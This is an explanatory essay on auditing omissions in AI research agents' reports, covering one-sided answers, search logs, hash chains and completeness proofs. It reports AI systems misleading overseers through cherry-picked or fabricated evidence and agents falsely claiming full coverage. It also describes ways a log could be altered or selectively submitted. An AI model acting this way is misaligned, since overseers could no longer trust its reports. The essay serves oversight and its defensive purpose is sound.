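# Auditing what an AI system left out: search logs, evidence sampling and opposing models

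## Why checking citations does not show what was left out

A research agent is a language model that runs searches, reads some of the documents they return and writes a report from them, usually with citations for its claims. Several companies sell such agents as "deep research" products, and people use them for questions whose sources they don't have time to read. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, must still decide whether to accept the report, typically with little time and only the report and its list of sources to go on.

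Most overseers will check a report by following its citations. This exposes invented sources and misquoted ones, but not misleading omissions, because a report that leaves out important evidence can still be true in every sentence. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the word "paltering" for literally true statements that serve to mislead. Their example is an assistant that praises a fund's strong historical returns and leaves out its high risks.

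Suppose an archive holds 10,025 documents, and an overseer asks a research agent whether a certain supplement lowers blood pressure. The agent reports that it does, citing 25 relevant studies from the archive. All 25 are real and cited correctly. The agent did not use the other 10,000 documents. Nearly all of those are irrelevant, but 25 are relevant studies, and most of these found no effect. The report therefore leaves out half of the relevant evidence. The overseer would not discover this by checking the citations, because they are all correct.

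### Soundness and completeness

A soundness check tests whether what the report states is true and supported by its sources. A completeness check tests whether anything is missing that would change the conclusion. (How large a change has to be before it counts is a question of materiality, which the overseer should settle in advance.)

To check soundness, an overseer follows the citation for each sentence in the report to a document and compares the two. The report lists everything to look up, which in the blood-pressure case means 25 studies. Checking completeness means starting from the documents and asking whether each one belonged in the report. The overseer can't get that list of documents from the report, because it doesn't mention the studies it left out. The list has to come from an evidence pool, a set of documents fixed before the check, against which to judge completeness. In the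 example, the pool is the archive, which contains 10,000 unused documents, of which one in 400 is relevant.

Checking citations more carefully cannot reveal what a report left out. A report is sound if every statement in it is true and has a source that supports it. Deleting a statement from a sound report leaves the others true and supported, so the report stays sound (setting aside sentences that depend on their neighbours for their meaning). An author can therefore remove every unwelcome finding without making the report unsound, and a checker then has fewer sentences to fault. A report is complete if it takes account of every document in the pool that would change its conclusion. Deleting statements can make a report incomplete, and a checker can detect this only by looking at the pool.

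### One-sided answers in deployed systems

The best-known audit of this problem in commercial products is by Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025), whose paper *DeepTRACE* was accepted for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR. They put 303 questions to nine public AI search engines and deep research agents through the ordinary web interfaces, and report results as of 27 August 2025. Experts in various fields contributed 135 of the questions. The other 168 came from ProCon, a nonpartisan site that sets out arguments on contested issues. These debate questions lean to one side in their wording, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

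A language model split each answer to a debate question into statements and labelled each statement as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement on each side. The search engines' answers were one-sided on between 48.7% (Bing Copilot) and 90.4% (GPT-4.5) of the debate questions. The deep research agents, which read more and write longer answers, mostly did no better. GPT-5's deep research mode was one-sided on 54.7%, Gemini's on 80.1% and Copilot's Think Deeper on 94.8%. You.com's ARI agent was the exception, at 0.0%.

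A high score for support and citation accuracy evidently guarantees very little about whether a system's answers are balanced, and vice versa. GPT-5's deep research mode had the best-supported answers of the deep research group. Only 12.5% of its relevant statements lacked support in the listed sources, and 79.1% of its citations were accurate, yet it gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions. ARI was never one-sided, but 62.9% of its relevant statements were unsupported and only 39.3% of its citations were accurate.

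Venkit and colleagues also asked GPT-5's deep research mode about banning bottled water in two ways. When they asked why we should ban it, the product argued mostly for a ban, and when they asked why we should not, it argued mostly against one. It could have found the material missing from each answer, since it found that material for the other.

There are reasons to discount the headline figures. A question that begins "why should we" asks for reasons on one side, and a system that supplies them is arguably doing as it was told. The paper reports how well its language-model judge agreed with people on two other tasks (rating an answer's confidence and deciding whether a source supports a statement), but not on sorting statements into for and against. The products are also more than a year old. The largest limitation is that the measure looks only at the text of the answer. In the blood-pressure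 case, one sentence about one study with no effect would make the report count as balanced, even if it still left out all the other missing studies. Where the evidence really does point one way, the measure would make the opposite error and count an accurate answer as one-sided. Even the "citation thoroughness" metric divides by the support that the *listed* sources could give, so a document outside the list cannot affect it. DeepTRACE shows that lopsided answers are common, but it cannot show how much contrary evidence was available, and it leaves answer completeness to future work.

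### Why an overseer of AI systems should care

Researchers began training language models to cite sources partly to help people oversee them. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to browse the web and collect references as it answered questions. They reasoned that a human labeler can judge whether a source supports a claim much more easily than whether the claim is true. They then optimised the model's answers against a prediction of what labelers would prefer, but warned that this rewards the model for choosing references that labelers will find convincing, even when those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in the way WebGPT accepted assumptions built into a question. In its announcement of the system, OpenAI said more bluntly that citations would eventually not be enough, because a sufficiently capable model would cherry-pick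 them. Both texts name debate as a possible remedy, a precursor of the opposing model that argues the contrary case from the same sources.

Some later evidence suggests the worry was sound. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model on human approval. Evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens. After RLHF, they approved the answers more often, by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points depending on the reward model, but the answers were hardly any more correct. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. According to the evaluators' feedback, the trained model defended wrong answers by cherry-picking evidence, fabricating it and making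 subtly fallacious arguments. The experiment used a small model that is now old, and it does not show how much of the effect came from selecting evidence and how much from inventing it.

The incentive does not depend on the details of that experiment. A system rewarded for convincing its overseer takes a risk if it makes false statements, because a soundness check can catch them, but it takes no such risk if it chooses true statements for their effect. Stricter citation checking, on its own, would probably push such a system away from fabricating evidence and towards selecting true evidence that persuades.

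The possibility of selective citation also makes honest reports harder to trust. If the evidence in a second archive really did favour the supplement, an agent that searched it thoroughly might produce a report that looks exactly like the one above, with 25 studies and 25 good citations. An overseer who knows that agents can pick their evidence has to discount both reports, especially if the conclusion is surprising. The honest agent then needs a way to show that it did not choose its evidence to fit the conclusion, and adding more citations of the same kind will not show this.

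It is unclear how readily current models drop inconvenient facts. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 model configurations three favourable and three adverse facts about a decision, in 160 scenarios, and asked for a short summary. Each model wrote one summary under neutral instructions and one in the role of an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. The goal hardly changed which facts the models included. The shift towards favourable facts was zero for GPT-5.4 and largest for the small Llama 3.1 8B, at about one fact in every eleven scenarios. But the models did put favourable facts earlier and use wording more favourable to the institution's goal. So an explicit motive to persuade does not automatically produce omission, at least when all six facts are in the prompt. A research agent facing thousands of documents is in a very different position, because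 it has to leave nearly all of them out. A completeness check would also miss the distortions that *JANUS* did find, since every fact is still there.

### Three places where evidence gets lost

A report can omit a relevant study because the agent never searched for it, because a search returned it but the agent did not open it, or because the agent read it but did not report it. Recent work has found agents making each of these omissions.

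An AI system can leave out evidence because its searches never found it. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that inspire new research, about half of the target papers did not appear in any search that an agent ran. About two-thirds of the target papers that an agent did see came from its first search, which used the query as written, and follow-up searches added few. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) offers a partial explanation in its finding that agents base new queries mostly on their own hypotheses instead of on leads in the results. An agent that starts with the hypothesis that the supplement works may never use the search terms that would bring up the null results.

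*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) planted a wrong hint in the question. The model Qwen3.5 adopted the hint in ten answers. In eight of those ten runs, the search results included the page with the right answer, but the agent opened it in only three. Another model, Nemotron, adopted the hint 21 times and never retrieved the page. These counts are small, but they show two agents making the same kind of error by missing the evidence at different stages.

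Agents also skip documents that a user has given them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 recent models to review folders of files small enough to fit in the model's context. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread, even though a single distinctive line was enough to count a file as read. Of those runs, 27.5% ended in a report that didn't mention the gap, and another 52.8% ended in a report that claimed full coverage. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read something from every file.

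An agent can retrieve evidence and still leave it out of its report. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tests agents that investigate computer intrusions, and compares their reports when they have full monitoring data with their reports when they have less. In one such comparison, 27.3% of the attack steps that lost adequate support in the report's citations had complete evidence in the agent's own query results. The agent had not obtained complete evidence for the other 72.7%. Under a different restriction on the data, the share lost despite complete evidence in the query results rose to 55.6%, so this share varies with the restriction.

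Missing evidence at one stage of a search can cause an agent to miss more at the next. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, describe how an early supporting document can lead an agent to issue similar queries, open more supporting results and stop before it finds any counterevidence. The finished report may still faithfully summarise everything the agent read. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) points out that a wrong answer alone does not show which component failed, and that different failures need different repairs.

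The place of the loss also determines which check has a chance of finding it.

| Check | Never searched for | Returned, not opened | Read, not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the citations | no | no | no |
| Reading the search log | no, though missing queries may be a clue | yes | yes |
| Sampling the unused documents | yes, within the pool | yes, within the pool | yes, within the pool |
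| Repeating the search independently | yes, if the second searcher finds it | yes, if the second searcher finds it | yes, if the second searcher finds it |
| Opposing model with the same sources | no | only if it also receives the unopened results | yes |

The search log records the agent's queries, the results returned, the documents opened and the point where the search stopped. It is the only item in the table that lets the overseer identify the step at which a study was lost. A random sample of the archive might turn up one of the 25 missing studies, but without a log the overseer could not tell whether the agent had ever seen it. A "yes" in the table means only that the check can detect the loss in principle. One in every 400 unused documents is relevant, so a small sample will usually contain no relevant documents.

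### The gap and the motive

None of these checks reveals why the evidence is missing. The 25 absent studies might use the supplement's chemical name, which the agent never searched for. The search engine might have ranked positive trials higher. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a benchmark, DeepHalluBench, in which agents favoured evidence they encountered early or repeatedly, and that habit could bias a report without any plan to do so. Or training might have taught the agent that confident reports earn approval. In each case, a perfect completeness check would show only that the report left out 25 relevant studies, most of which found no effect.

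Smyth and colleagues avoid having to infer intent by comparing an agent's claims about its work with the transcript of that work. An overseer can also assess omissions without inferring intent. The motive makes no difference to the decision at hand, because a conclusion about the supplement that ignores half of the relevant studies is equally unreliable whether the agent hid them or never found them. The motive matters more when deciding whether to keep using the agent, but a single report is poor evidence of motive. Omissions that consistently favored the side that earns approval across many reports would be better evidence, although a biased search engine could also produce that pattern.

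## Deciding what a complete answer would have to include

Before opening the report, an overseer needs to decide which documents make up the evidence pool, what makes a document relevant, and how much an omission must change the conclusion to count as material. For the supplement, the pool could be the archive of 10,025 documents as it stood on a certain date. The relevance rule could admit every randomised trial in adults that compared the supplement, under any of its names, with a placebo and measured blood pressure, whatever the result.

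The margin has to be a number. Suppose the 25 cited studies found an average fall in blood pressure of 5 mmHg (millimetres of mercury), and the 25 missing studies found an average fall of 1 mmHg. If each study counts equally, the average across all 50 is 3 mmHg. The overseer might decide that a change of more than 1 mmHg would matter to patients, and set the margin there.

An overseer who makes these choices after seeing the report can reach almost any verdict. To clear the agent, the overseer could set the margin at 3 mmHg, or notice that most of the null trials used a low dose and exclude low doses. An overseer who wants to fault the agent could set the margin at 0.1 mmHg, so that leaving out a single typical null study becomes a material omission, or add a second archive that the agent never had access to. Each choice is defensible on its own, so a reader who sees only the verdict can't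 tell that the overseer chose the criteria to produce it.

An overseer who decides early may learn from the report that the pool was badly chosen, for instance because it leaves out a journal that the agent was right to search. The overseer can still correct the pool, but should record the change and the reason for it, and include the new source's evidence on both sides of the question.

### Tracing from the records to the accounts

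Financial auditors have a similar problem. A company's accounts can mislead by including sales that never happened or by leaving out debts the company owes. When managers present accounts as fair, they claim, openly or by implication, that the accounts have neither fault. *AS 1105*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of US public companies, calls such claims assertions and treats these two separately. The existence assertion is that the recorded assets, debts and transactions are real. The completeness assertion is that the accounts include every transaction and account they should.

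An auditor can test existence by picking a recorded sale and looking for the shipping document behind it. To test completeness, the auditor has to start with shipping documents and look for the matching sales in the accounts, because a sale the company never recorded can't turn up in a sample of recorded sales. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* says more generally that the auditor has to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. For unrecorded debts, it suggests looking at later payments. A company that leaves a supplier's bill out of its December accounts will usually still have to pay it, and the auditor can trace the January payment back to the bill.

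Auditors must test whether the information a company gives them is complete, and PCAOB guidance generally ranks evidence from knowledgeable independent sources above evidence from inside the company. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't supply the evidence used to check its own report. If the overseer asks the agent for a list of all the relevant studies and checks the report against that list, the check shows only whether the agent is consistent.

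### What a register of drug trials exposed

Medicine has a well-documented case of a completeness check that worked. Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to seek approval for a drug, and specify their methods in advance. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) looked for journal articles matching 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that the FDA had reviewed. They searched two databases and the reference lists of review articles, then wrote to the manufacturers. For 23 of the trials (31%), they found no publication.

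| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as positive despite the FDA's view | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) looked positive, compared with 38 of 74 (51%) in the FDA's files. Reading the journals more carefully would not have revealed the second figure.

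In the 11 trials in the fourth column, authors chose the criterion after seeing the result. In each, the main outcome the company had named in advance showed no significant benefit, and the article presented a different, positive result as the main one. Nine of the articles left out the original main outcome. Turner and colleagues could detect the switch because the companies had committed to a main outcome before the trials began.

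Missing trials explain only part of the distortion. The average effect size (the difference between drug and placebo, in standard deviations) was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's files. For the published trials alone, the FDA's own data gave 0.37. So roughly 0.06 of the gap came from unpublished trials and 0.04 from the way journals reported the published ones. An overseer who only counted missing documents would have overlooked the second part. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether sponsors had held back the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

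The unpublished share also varied widely by drug. In the same data, it ranged from 0% for fluoxetine to 67% for bupropion, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. If research agents vary as much from question to question, an agent's average omission rate will be a poor guide to any single report. *Reporting bias in medical research* collects examples from 40 medical conditions, so the problem is not limited to antidepressants.

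A follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%) in line with the FDA's view, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The inflation in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. Between the two periods, new rules began requiring companies to register trials publicly and report their results. It is plausible that people leave out less when they know others can check, but the study can't establish this because it had so few trials and no comparison group without the new rules.

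### Closed pools and the open web

The FDA's files are a closed pool, meaning that someone can list everything in them. A court's case file, a company's archive and the archive in the supplement example are also closed pools. The overseer can count the documents in a closed pool and, given enough time, read them all.

A closed pool of evidence can still have gaps. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* used data requested from the FDA on trials of six antidepressants. The files did not cover trials that companies ran after approval, and they lacked the average improvement for nine trials that had found no significant benefit. The paper recovered four of those nine averages from a manufacturer's website. Negative results like these are the most important ones to look for when checking whether the evidence is complete.

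Nobody knows how many relevant documents exist on the open web, because pages appear, change and disappear, and different search engines reach different parts of it. An overseer can therefore make a testable claim of completeness only about named sources on named dates, for instance "no material omission among the trials listed in these two registers on 1 September".

Researchers who evaluate search engines can make a closed pool from a collection too large to read. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done for a 2019 test set drawn from about 8.8 million passages. The organisers gathered the top ten results from each of 75 search systems, added about 100 more passages per query with another tool, had people judge only those, and assumed that everything else was irrelevant. An overseer could do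 something similar by running a fixed list of queries through several search tools and saving a copy of every result, but evidence that all of the tools miss would never enter the pool. Even specialists have this problem. NIST, the US standards institute that runs these evaluations, discourages the use of a later test set because its collection had grown so much that the pool was no longer a fair sample.

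Results from one pool also don't carry over to another. NIST's *Evaluation*, a set of slides on search evaluation, warns that even a subset of a collection is a different collection, and that comparing scores across collections is invalid. An agent that omits nothing material when searching a medical database may still omit a great deal when searching the web.

### A test for materiality

Let P be all the relevant evidence in the pool, and R the part of it that the report takes into account. Let C be a fixed procedure that turns a body of evidence into a conclusion, expressed as a number, and let m be the margin. The omission is material if

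|C(P) − C(R)| > m

In the supplement case, C is the average fall in blood pressure across studies. C(R) is 5 mmHg, C(P) is 3 mmHg and m is 1 mmHg. The difference between C(R) and C(P) is 2 mmHg, which is greater than m, so the omission is material.

To calculate C(P) exactly, the overseer would have to find and read all the relevant evidence, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. The overseer can still use the test to work out how much missing evidence a check must detect. If the report is missing k studies that average 1 mmHg, adding them lowers the conclusion by 4 × k/(25 + k) mmHg. Eight missing studies lower it by 0.97, and nine by 1.06. The overseer therefore needs a check that would detect nine relevant studies among 10,000 unused documents, but it could fail to detect them if only three were missing.

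The same arithmetic helps with documents that the overseer can't open. Under PCAOB rules, an auditor need not pursue unavailable items if the conclusion would stand with all of them counted as wrong. Suppose the overseer finds six relevant studies behind a paywall and no other omissions. Even if all six found no effect, the average would fall only to 4.03 mmHg, which is within the margin. With a seventh, the average could fall outside the margin, so the overseer would have to obtain some of the studies.

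Missing evidence can also make a conclusion much less certain without changing its value. If the missing studies averaged 5 mmHg but disagreed wildly with one another, the estimate would stay the same, but a reader should trust it less. The overseer can therefore apply the test again to a measure of confidence, such as the width of the estimate's uncertainty range, with a separate margin. For questions without a numerical answer, C could be the probability that a careful reader assigns to the conclusion after reading the evidence.

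Choosing C is most of the difficulty. Suppose a report leaves out ten documents that describe the same trial, which found a fall of 1 mmHg. The omission lowers the conclusion by a material 1.14 mmHg if C averages over documents, but by an immaterial 0.15 mmHg if C averages over trials. C should average over trials, because writing up a result ten times does not make it more likely to be true. Turner and colleagues did this by counting only the first article when a trial had several. An overseer who counts documents will also give too much credit to a report that cites ten write-ups of one favourable trial.

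A retraction has the opposite effect, because one short notice can matter more than many studies. Suppose a large trial with a result of 9 mmHg has half the weight in the report's average, and the other 24 trials average 1 mmHg. The report's conclusion is again 5 mmHg. If the agent left out a notice retracting the large trial, the correct figure is 1 mmHg. A procedure that treated the notice as just another document without a measurement would leave the conclusion at 5 mmHg. The relevance rule has to include documents that bear on the reliability of other documents, and C has to remove whatever they discredit.

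Contrary evidence isn't always material. Suppose 25 good trials find an average fall of 5 mmHg, and the agent leaves out one tiny, badly run trial that found a rise of 5 mmHg. Including it at full weight would reduce the average fall by only about 0.4 mmHg, and a sensible C would give it much less weight, so the omission wouldn't make the report worse. But the overseer needs to write down in advance what makes a trial weak, because calling a study weak is an easy way to dismiss an unwelcome result.

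Some omissions matter only in combination. Suppose an unused equipment list shows that 20 of the 25 cited trials used the same model of blood-pressure monitor, and an unused article from an engineering journal reports that this model gradually starts to read too low. An overseer who tested each omission separately would dismiss both, but together they suggest that much of the apparent benefit came from the monitor. The 25 missing studies are a simpler case, since a typical one changes the average by only 0.15 mmHg, while all 25 change it by 2 mmHg. The test should therefore compare the report with all of the relevant evidence at once. Auditors likewise have to consider misstatements in combination, and they set the tolerable amount for each account with possible errors elsewhere in mind.

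### When experts disagree about what is relevant

All of this assumes that people can agree on which documents are relevant, and often they don't. Researchers measure agreement by having several people judge the same documents and calculating the overlap, which is the number of judgements they have in common divided by the total. Parry and colleagues list three earlier studies with overlaps of 0.30, 0.36 and 0.49. When they had new assessors re-judge the 2019 test set, the overlap with the original judgements was only 0.15 on a four-grade scale, and between 0.45 and 0.48 when they reduced the scale to yes or no. Lawyers do not obviously do better. In a study by Barnett and Godjevac, seven teams reviewed 28,000 documents for a legal case. All seven agreed on 43% of the documents, but they mostly agreed on which to reject, and unanimously accepted only 9%.

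Cormack and Grossman (2017) quote an influential conclusion by Ellen Voorhees of NIST, based on her own figures, that a search system can in practice find at most 65% of the relevant documents, with 65% of what it returns being relevant. Her reason was that people agree with one another only to about that level. If she is right, an overseer can hardly fault an agent for missing a third of the relevant evidence. Cormack and Grossman argue that systems can do considerably better, and that it is a mistake to treat one person's judgements as the truth.

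Researchers who compare search engines can tolerate a lot of disagreement between assessors, because the ranking of the engines hardly changes when the assessors do. Parry and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.9 between the rankings. A comparison of two agents on the same pool would probably also come out the same with a different assessor. But an overseer deciding whether to accept a particular report needs to know how much is missing in absolute terms, and that figure changes with the assessor.

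Some of the disagreement comes from vague questions. One query in the test set was "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is difficulty in speaking). One assessor imagined a patient's brother or sister who wanted to know what to expect. Another, imagining a reader with medical knowledge who needed only the link between the two conditions, rejected nearly every document. A written relevance rule ought to help, although the evidence is thin. Parry and colleagues gave assessors a fixed description of the need behind three of the queries, and concluded that the query's ambiguity still mattered most.

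*Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) attributes much of the rest to plain error. Grossman and Cormack first asked eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, which of 25 printed Ts were taller than they were wide, without letting them use a ruler. Some pairs agreed on only 12% of the letters, though a ruler would have settled every case. They then examined a 2009 exercise in which a senior lawyer for each topic wrote guidelines and heard appeals against the first reviewers' decisions. The senior lawyers overturned 2,652 of them. Grossman and Cormack reread a sample and thought the senior lawyer was clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%. They thought the answer was open to argument in only 5%.

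That is encouraging for anyone writing a relevance rule, but the figures probably overstate it. The participating teams chose which decisions to appeal, and presumably favoured the ones they expected to win. Grossman had herself been the senior lawyer for one of the topics. When she judged ten disputed documents again without seeing her earlier answers, she reached the same answer on only five.

The overseer needs to resolve only the disagreements that could change the verdict. Suppose a stricter assessor accepts all 25 of the cited studies but only 15 of the 25 missing ones, and those 15 also average 1 mmHg. The omission still shifts the conclusion by 1.5 mmHg, which is material. The verdict changes only if the assessor accepts eight or fewer of the missing studies. When two reasonable readings of the relevance rule give different verdicts, the overseer should report both.

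Language models can do much of the judging, with somewhat lower reliability than people. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two assessors agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In an image-search study, *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), three people reached 0.64 to 0.68 with one another, and OpenAI's o3 model reached 0.57 to 0.61 with each of them. *TRUE* (2025) reports much lower values on text, about 0.20 to 0.45. Some of that gap may reflect uncertainty among the people. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a test set in Brazilian Portuguese, the human assessors differed by one grade in 225 cases, and every model matched at least one of them in at least 73% of those cases.

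Even a small error rate can greatly inflate the count of omissions when relevant documents are rare. Of the 10,000 unused documents in the archive, 9,975 are irrelevant. A model that wrongly accepted 1% of those would add about 100 false omissions to the 25 real ones, making the agent look far worse than it was. Someone has to recheck the accepted documents before counting them, which here means reading about 125 documents instead of 10,000.

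## What a search log must record, and how to know the log is whole

Once the pool, the relevance rule and the margin are settled, an overseer can start looking for missing studies in the record of the agent's own search. The record must be detailed enough for someone else to reconstruct what information the agent had at each step.

| Field | What to store | What an overseer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
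| Query | The exact text, in order, including queries that failed or found nothing | Look for slanted or missing search terms, and run the query again |
| Time | When the query went out | Avoid blaming the agent for documents that appeared later |
| Search tool | Its name, settings and index version | Tell whether a rerun differs because the index changed |
| Filters | Limits on date, language or type, and any cap on the number of results | See which documents could never have appeared |
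| Results | Every item returned, with its rank and the preview text | Find evidence the agent passed over, and compare the finds of two separate searches |
| Documents opened | Which ones, and how much of each reached the model | Separate evidence the agent never read from evidence it read and left out |
| Text | A copy of each document, or a hash (a short digital fingerprint) | Check citations against the version the agent read |
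| Stopping | Whether a limit, an error or the model's own choice ended the search | Judge whether the search stopped too early |

The list of results is the most important field to require. Suppose a search for the supplement's brand name returned a null trial in twelfth place, and the agent opened only the first ten results. If the log lists only the documents the agent opened, an auditor can't distinguish that trial from one that no query returned. The preview text also matters because the agent used it to decide what to open. Skipping a study whose preview reported no effect is a worse sign than skipping one with an uninformative title.

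The reason for stopping is harder to record, because an agent that reached its search limit could finish with the same documents as one that stopped as soon as it had 25 favourable studies. Software can record that the agent reached a limit. If the model chose to stop, the only explanation available is in the model's own output, and the log should label it as such. If the software selects documents partly at random, it should also store each document's probability of selection, because auditors may need it later to estimate what is missing.

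The log should also link each claim in the report to a specific passage in a source document. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Checking only that a number appeared somewhere in the files would have passed 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. A research agent could make the same mistake by attributing one trial's figure to another, though the study did not test this.

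### What systematic reviewers already report

Systematic reviews, which try to gather all the studies on a question, depend on searches that their readers don't see. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) is a sixteen-item checklist for reporting those searches. Reviewers who follow it paste in every search exactly as they ran it, justify any limits, give the date of the last search, and state how many records each source returned. They also name both the database and the platform they used to search it. MEDLINE, a large medical database, is available through at least ten platforms, and the choice can change the results.

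Most of this carries over to research agents, but an agent's log has to record more. Under PRISMA-S, reviewers report the total number of records from each source. A reader who repeats the search and gets a very different total has reason to suspect an error or a major change in the database. But the total doesn't show which documents the reviewers passed over. The checklist also doesn't require reviewers to explain their choice of search terms. And because it is a guide only to reporting a search, a poor search can still satisfy all sixteen items.

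The order of queries also matters more for an agent than for a review team, which can plan its queries in advance. An agent usually writes each query after reading the results of the last, so the order may show, for example, that once it found one supporting study, it looked only for more.

Systematic reviews also show the risk of relying on people to document their own work. Rethlefsen and colleagues cite a finding that, even with a librarian among the authors, only 64% of reviews included reproducible searches.

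### Who should write the log

A language model can't search by itself. It produces a request, and ordinary software sends that request to a search engine and puts the results into the model's context. Since every query and result passes through this software, the software can write the log without involving the model.

The alternative is to ask the agent what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing summaries with software-written logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. The summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. Another model, reconstructing the types of action from the summary alone, recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

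Some of that gap is harmless, since a summary needn't mention every file the agent opened. These were also coding agents, and an agent told to list every search would presumably do better. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its summary resembled the plan instead of what it had done. If research agents behave the same way, one that planned to search for null results but never did might still report the search.

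The agent should be able to reach documents only through the logging software, and should not be able to edit the log. An agent that can run its own code may be able to download pages directly, and the log would then look complete but omit those pages.

Even a perfect log leaves out two things. The first is what the model learned in training. Its training data may have included some of the 25 missing studies, so it could have had reason to doubt the supplement without retrieving them. It could also have based its conclusion on its training and searched only for studies to cite. Narrow, one-sided queries might hint at this, but the log can't confirm it.

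The other is any search the agent didn't make. An overseer who knows the supplement's chemical name can see that no query used it. The log can't show what a query with that name would have returned, so the overseer has to run one.

### Making changes to the log detectable

The company that runs the agent may also store the log, and it may have an interest in how the report looks. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same value. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the log entries, let h be the hash function, and let | mean joining two pieces of text. Starting from an agreed value H₀, the software calculates

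Hᵢ = h(Hᵢ₋₁ | Eᵢ)

Each value depends on the entry before it and, through that entry, on all earlier ones. Suppose entry 17 of a 60-entry log holds a result list full of null trials. Deleting or editing that entry changes H₁₇ and every later value, including the last, H₆₀.

This alone gives little protection, because whoever holds the log can alter entry 17 and recalculate the rest of the chain. The software therefore has to send H₆₀ to an independent timestamping service, which signs the value and the time. A log altered later won't match the signed value. The service receives only the hash, which reveals nothing about the search.

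A timestamp proves that the log existed by a certain time, but the company can still rewrite entries before then. Sending a value for timestamping every few minutes during the run leaves less time to do this. The log also needs a closing entry giving the total number of entries. Without one, the company could hand over only the first 16 entries with an earlier timestamp and claim that the search ended there.

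A company could also run the agent ten times and submit only the log it liked best, since all ten logs would have valid chains. To prevent this, the company could register the question and a run number with the outside service before each run, much as drug companies register trials before they know the results. An overseer who sees ten registrations and one log can then ask for the other nine logs.

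A hash chain can't reveal entries that the software never wrote. To find those, the overseer needs a record from another source, just as an auditor checks shipping documents for unrecorded sales. The search provider's records would work. If the provider charged for 63 queries and the log contains 60, three are missing.

### Proving that a result list omits no match

The log may accurately record a result list that was itself incomplete. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search provider might suppress unfavourable items about a sponsor or answer from an old copy of its database. Neither the agent nor its log would show anything wrong.

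Database researchers have worked out how to detect records missing from the answers to simple queries. In *Verifying Completeness of Relational Query Answers from Online Servers*, Pang and Tan (2008) consider a trusted owner who prepares a database and an untrusted server that answers queries from it. They want proof that every record in an answer is genuine and that no matching record is left out. These two requirements are close to the soundness and completeness checks for a report.

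The owner can first commit to the contents of the database with a Merkle tree. The owner hashes every record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. The owner then signs and publishes the root, which would change if any record changed. To prove that a record belongs to the database, the server supplies the record and the hashes needed to recalculate the root from it. For the archive of 10,025 documents, that takes at most 14 hashes.

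This shows that a result is genuine. To show that none is missing, the owner has to sort the records before building the tree. Suppose the archive held only five trials, with 40, 120, 150, 180 and 260 participants, and someone asks for all trials with between 100 and 200. The server returns the three matches and the records on either side, with 40 and 260 participants. The tree proves that these five records occupy consecutive positions in the sorted list, so no match can be missing. If the server dropped the trial with 150 participants, there would be a gap in the positions.

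The drawback is that the user sees two records that were not part of the answer and may be confidential. Pang and Tan avoid this by having the owner sign each record together with hashed versions of its neighbours. The owner hashes each neighbour as many times as the difference between its value and the record's. The signature on the 180-participant trial therefore covers the 260-participant record hashed 80 times (260 − 180). The server supplies that record hashed 60 times (260 − 200). The user hashes it another 20 times (200 − 180) and checks that the result fits the signature. The user learns that the next trial has more than 200 participants, but not how many.

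Suppose the server hides the 180-participant trial by claiming that the answer ends at 150. The signature on the 150-participant trial covers the 180-participant record hashed 30 times (180 − 150). The user will apply 50 more hashes (200 − 150) to whatever the server supplies, so the server would need to supply that record hashed minus 20 times. That would mean running the hash function backwards, which is infeasible.

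Empty answers need an extra step because a server could present a gap between two neighbouring records elsewhere in the list as false proof that nothing matches. Pang and Tan prevent this by placing an additional signed record in each gap, which ties the proof to that position. This matters for omission checks because "no contrary studies found" is an empty answer.

### From databases to text and meaning

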